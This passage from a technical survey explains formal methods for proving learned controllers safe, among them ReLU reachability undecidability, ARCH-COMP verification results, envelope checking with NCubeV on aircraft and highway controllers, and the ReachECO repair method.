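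The "relative degree" in the title is the number of steps between an action and its effect on the constraint. For the stop-sign car it is 2, because the pedals change the speed and the speed changes the position. Braking at the sign would be too late, so the affine region must begin early enough for the car to stop. Bouvier and colleagues tested their method on an inverted pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing. Their proof covers deterministic systems, which always react the same way to the same action.

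In a hybrid system, a jump could carry the state across such a region. *Learning Control Policies to Provably Satisfy Hard Affine Constraints* (Shrivastava, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second affine region, which the system enters before the jump. There the policy steers away from states that the jump would turn into unsafe ones. One test system is a paddle that juggles a ball, whose velocity changes instantly at each impact. On this system and on a pendulum with restricted movement, the learned policies always satisfied the constraint and performed better than policies from reward shaping or learned barrier functions.

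The method works only if a linear inequality describes the safe states and each jump changes the state by an affine formula. Shrivastava and colleagues prove safety under additional conditions. A safety proof for a system with unknown equations always needs some conditions of this kind, because no finite number of observations can rule out a sudden change of behaviour in an untested state.

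## Proving a trained neural network controller safe

A shield checks every action while the system runs. Once training is over, the network no longer changes, so one could instead try to prove in advance that a car with this particular controller never passes the sign, and the car would then need no constraint at runtime. Although a trained network is just a long formula with known numbers, no algorithm can do this for every network, even if the plant does nothing.

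### A network that runs a program

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that no algorithm can decide for every system controlled by a ReLU network whether it ever reaches a given set of states. Each ReLU in the network computes a sum of its inputs, with fixed weights, plus a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network reads the state and outputs a control value, the plant computes the next state, and the cycle repeats. The result holds even if the plant only passes the network's output back as the next state.

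The proof uses two-counter machines again. The state consists of three numbers: the current line L and the counters C and D. One pass through the network carries out one instruction. For example, line 7 of the earlier multiplication program was "if C is not 0, go to line 3". Four ReLUs can carry it out:

```
p  =  relu(L − 7)        q  =  relu(7 − L)
a  =  relu(1 − p − q)    1 on line 7, otherwise 0
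z  =  relu(a − C)        1 on line 7 if C = 0, otherwise 0
L′ =  L − 4a + 5z
```

On line 7, L′ is 3 if C is positive and 8 if C is zero. On every other line, a and z are both zero, so L stays the same. Addition is simpler because the network only adds a to both the line number and the counter.

Schilling and Zimmermann build one such block for each line and run all the blocks side by side. Only the block for the current line changes the state. The halting line has no block, so the state stops changing once it reaches that line, which happens exactly when the machine halts. For the multiplication program, twelve passes take the state from (1, 0, 0) to (8, 0, 6).

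These networks have only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and all their weights are integers. Longer programs need wider layers, but not more of them. One hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs may grow, because seven passes through a wide, shallow network can replace one pass through the deep one.

This network stores its counters as whole numbers rather than the ever smaller fractions used by the hybrid automaton, so it needs unlimited range instead of unlimited precision. Limiting the range would not make the problem decidable, because an older proof by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag uses units whose output never exceeds 1.

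### A limited number of passes

It is decidable whether a single pass through the network can turn an input from one region into an output in another. Each ReLU outputs either its sum or zero. Once we fix which ReLUs output zero, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly determine whether such an input exists. But a network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ such combinations. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for regions with flat sides, and all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

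Schilling and Zimmermann prove that reachability is still semi-decidable with unlimited passes if the plant has finitely many modes, follows a linear formula in each, and switches only at fixed ticks. More generally, the result holds for any plant where a finite automaton can read the binary digits of the inputs and outputs and check that they match. An algorithm can then examine one pass, two passes and so on, for infinitely many starting states at once, but this search cannot confirm safety.

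Most tools for the whole loop therefore enclose all states reachable within a time limit, alternating between the network and the plant. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report on four of them in the neural network category of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition. The table shows each tool's proof time in seconds for selected tasks. A dash means that there was no proof.

| Task | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
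|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 6 s | 412 | 135 | – | – |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | – | – | – | – |

The two robot controllers have the same size and task, but the one trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points was much easier to verify. The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse some larger networks in isolation. In the docking task, simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but CORA's enclosure grows too large to prove this.

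Mitsch points out in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that a safety guarantee for a few seconds is little evidence that a flight of several hours will be safe. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, explains that a longer time limit does not help much because the approximation errors compound from step to step. Newer verifiers, such as the one in *Closing the Loop* (2026), still require a fixed number of steps.

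### Checking the network against an envelope

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid the time limit by splitting the problem in two. They first take a control envelope that somebody has already proved safe for unlimited time, with its invariant J and its controller monitor. They then check that the network obeys the envelope in every state inside J:

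```
J(x, v)  ∧  a = network(x, v)   →   monitor(x, v, a)
```

This formula contains no loop and no differential equation. If it is valid, the envelope allows the network's action in every state of J, and the existing proof shows that the car will still be in J at the next decision. The same argument applies to every later decision. For ReLU networks and polynomial constraints, the formula belongs to real arithmetic, so its validity is decidable.

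This does not contradict the undecidability theorem, because the method needs an invariant as an input and, although any network that passes the check is safe, it can reject a safe network. This can happen when the network chooses forbidden actions only in states that the car never reaches, or when the envelope is stricter than necessary.

#### A network with one ReLU

The stop-sign car is simple enough to do the check by hand. Suppose again that it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, brakes at 4 and decides every half second. A limiter keeps its speed at or below 20 metres per second. With d for the distance to the sign, the envelope allows acceleration if

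```
8d  ≥  v² + 6v + 3
```

Suppose training has produced a network with a single ReLU, which accelerates if y is positive and otherwise brakes fully:

```
y  =  d − 2v − 2 · relu(v − 10) − 1
```

Braking is always allowed, so only acceleration needs checking. The ReLU divides the problem into two cases. Up to 10 metres per second, the network accelerates if d > 2v + 1. At these speeds, 8(2v + 1) is at least v² + 6v + 3, so the network stays within the envelope. Above 10 metres per second, it accelerates if d > 4v − 19, which guarantees enough distance only up to about 16.7 metres per second.

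The check therefore fails and produces a counterexample. At 18 metres per second and 54 metres from the sign, y is 1 and the car accelerates. Half a second later it is travelling at 19 metres per second with 44.75 metres left, but it needs 45.125 metres to stop, so it will pass the sign by 37.5 centimetres.

Changing the second weight from 2 to 2.5 ensures that the car never passes the sign. Above 10 metres per second, the network then accelerates the car only if d > 4.5v − 24, which is enough distance at every speed up to 20.

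The proof depends on the speed limiter, because at 21 metres per second the new network would again accelerate too late. Networks are usually reliable only in the range of states they were trained on, so Teuber and colleagues let the user add such limits to the model. The proof then does not cover runs that exceed the limits, and the engineer has to make sure the real system stays within them.

#### Collision avoidance for aircraft

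Real networks have far more cases. Standard network verifiers also accept only linear constraints, whereas the constraints from hybrid systems usually contain squares and complicated combinations of "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues' tool, NCubeV, encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the resulting linear problems to a standard verifier. Some of the counterexamples the verifier returns arise only from this approximation, so NCubeV checks each one against the original constraints. The network is linear in the region around a counterexample, so this exact check needs only as many variables as the network has inputs.

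Teuber and colleagues applied NCubeV to networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, such as by climbing or descending. Each previous piece of advice has its own network, with 270 ReLUs. The researchers took the envelope from an existing dL proof about aircraft collision avoidance. A simple method of splitting the constraint could have produced up to 39 trillion cases, but NCubeV needed about 19,000.

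If the other aircraft flies level, two of the eight networks checked are safe for unlimited time. These are the networks used when the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six are unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one counterexample, the pilot is already climbing when the network advises a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. If the other aircraft may also climb or descend, even the two safe networks have counterexamples.

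The competition includes a similar task with smaller networks, but it covers ten seconds and starting altitudes within a 4-foot band. The proofs by Teuber and colleagues cover altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet in either direction. The researchers consider 270 ReLUs close to the limit of what anyone can currently verify over a network's full range of inputs.

### A car on a simulated highway

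*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the same method to a car that follows another on a single-lane highway. The case study came with a simulator for training the controller. In the dL model, the car in front may brake as hard as possible at any moment, and the following car may have weaker brakes. The invariant is that if both cars brake, they will be at least one car length apart when they stop.

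Prebet and colleagues could not use the controllers supplied with the case study because the "brake" action did not always brake. It lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. They trained their own network, whose actions match the written specification.

This network performed flawlessly in the simulator, but NCubeV found 14,917 regions of counterexamples in 3.6 hours. Prebet and colleagues then simulated one run from each region. With the simulator's normal traffic, 538 of the runs ended in a crash, and braking would have prevented every one of them. When the car in front made an emergency stop, 3,593 of the runs ended in a crash.

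A further test consisted of 1,000 runs from states in which a crash was avoidable, with the car in front braking hard and the following car's brakes at their weakest. The network crashed in 996 of them. With a shield based on the same dL proof, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

Prebet and colleagues attribute the failures to the simulator. Its cars rarely brake hard, its brakes always work at full strength, and it starts from only a small part of the possible situations. They trained a second network with frequent emergency stops and more varied starting states. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with hard braking, but NCubeV found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. Runs from these regions led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops.

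In 221 of the simulations, the car crashed even if it made an emergency stop at once, which the dL proof rules out. The simulator was wrong in these cases. It uses Euler's method, and the crashes disappeared with shorter time steps.

### Repairing a controller that fails

A list of counterexamples does not directly show how to correct the network. The second highway network still had thousands of counterexamples after its improved training, and retraining can also introduce new errors in states where the old network was safe. Blocking only the last action before a crash is often too late to prevent it.

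*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes ReachECO, a method that repairs an unsafe controller by changing only the decisions that make it unsafe. It works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. Kresse and colleagues use a type of controller that can be trained like a neural network but also described exactly as a digital circuit.

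ReachECO encloses the reachable states step by step until the enclosure touches an unsafe state. It then looks for a different action one step earlier. If none helps, it goes back another step and looks for an action that lets the system stay safe for two steps, and so on. It also records states from which it has proved a crash unavoidable. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver searches for a choice that satisfies all of them. ReachECO then resumes verification from the earliest step the repair affects.

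If all states reachable at the next step are already in the current enclosure, the enclosure is an invariant, so the guarantee has no time limit. This happened in every run on a cruise-control task. The table compares the methods' results on this task, averaged over five controllers. "Known" means the method received the exact set of states in which a crash is unavoidable.

| Method | Unavoidable crashes | Time (s) | Actions changed | Proved safe |
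|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Known | 2 | 8% | Yes |
| Retraining on counterexamples, same type of controller | Known | 25 | 97% | Yes |
| Retraining on counterexamples, ReLU network | Known | 1,760 | 48% | Yes |
| ReachECO, with full braking as the only new action | Unknown | 19 | 13% | Yes |
| Retraining without a verifier, ReLU network | Unknown | 47 | 41% | No |

The repairs also increased the average reward, from 2,434 to 3,861. ReachECO runs much faster when it is given the largest invariant in advance, because it then never has to look more than one step ahead. On a smaller version of the task, with 11 actions, the repair took 3 seconds with the invariant. Without it, the repair took 29 seconds if ReachECO recorded unavoidable crashes along the way and 163 seconds if it did not.

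Kresse and colleagues also repaired three controllers of their own for spacecraft docking, a task based on the one that no tool solved in the competition. In the least safe of the three, they had to change 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a per cent of the total. In a third task, a car controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs but did not pass verification. The proof succeeded after ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. Some of these changes may have been unnecessary, since the enclosures can include states that the car never reaches.

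Kresse and colleagues prove that every controller ReachECO returns is safe in the model and that the search always ends, though it may end without a repair. If the search tries every action and the solver has enough time, it finds a repair whenever one exists that its enclosures are precise enough to confirm. All three tasks have few variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main open challenge.

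### What the proof assumes about the car

The networks in these proofs receive positions and speeds as numbers, but a real car has to get them from cameras or other sensors. A network that works directly on images is much harder to check, because no formula describes all the images a camera might record 54 metres from a stop sign.

The check can allow for measurement error if the error has a known limit. At every speed, the corrected one-ReLU network requires at least 62.5 centimetres more distance than the constraint does, so it stays safe if the sensor overestimates the distance by up to that much, provided the speed measurement is exact. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses value functions to address uncertain states.

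The proof also assumes that the model of the plant is accurate. With the weaker brakes from the earlier example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second may accelerate only if it is at least 25.4 metres away, but the corrected network accelerates from as close as 21 metres. A verified network does not need a monitor for its own actions, but Mitsch recommends keeping one to check that the model is accurate. If the network continues to learn, the verification has to be repeated after every change, whereas a shield works with any controller.

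Even a change in timing can invalidate a proof. Three tools in the competition proved that a network steers a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second if the network acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, and in that model the same network fails to meet the requirement. An envelope proof avoids this problem because it covers every interval between actions up to ε.
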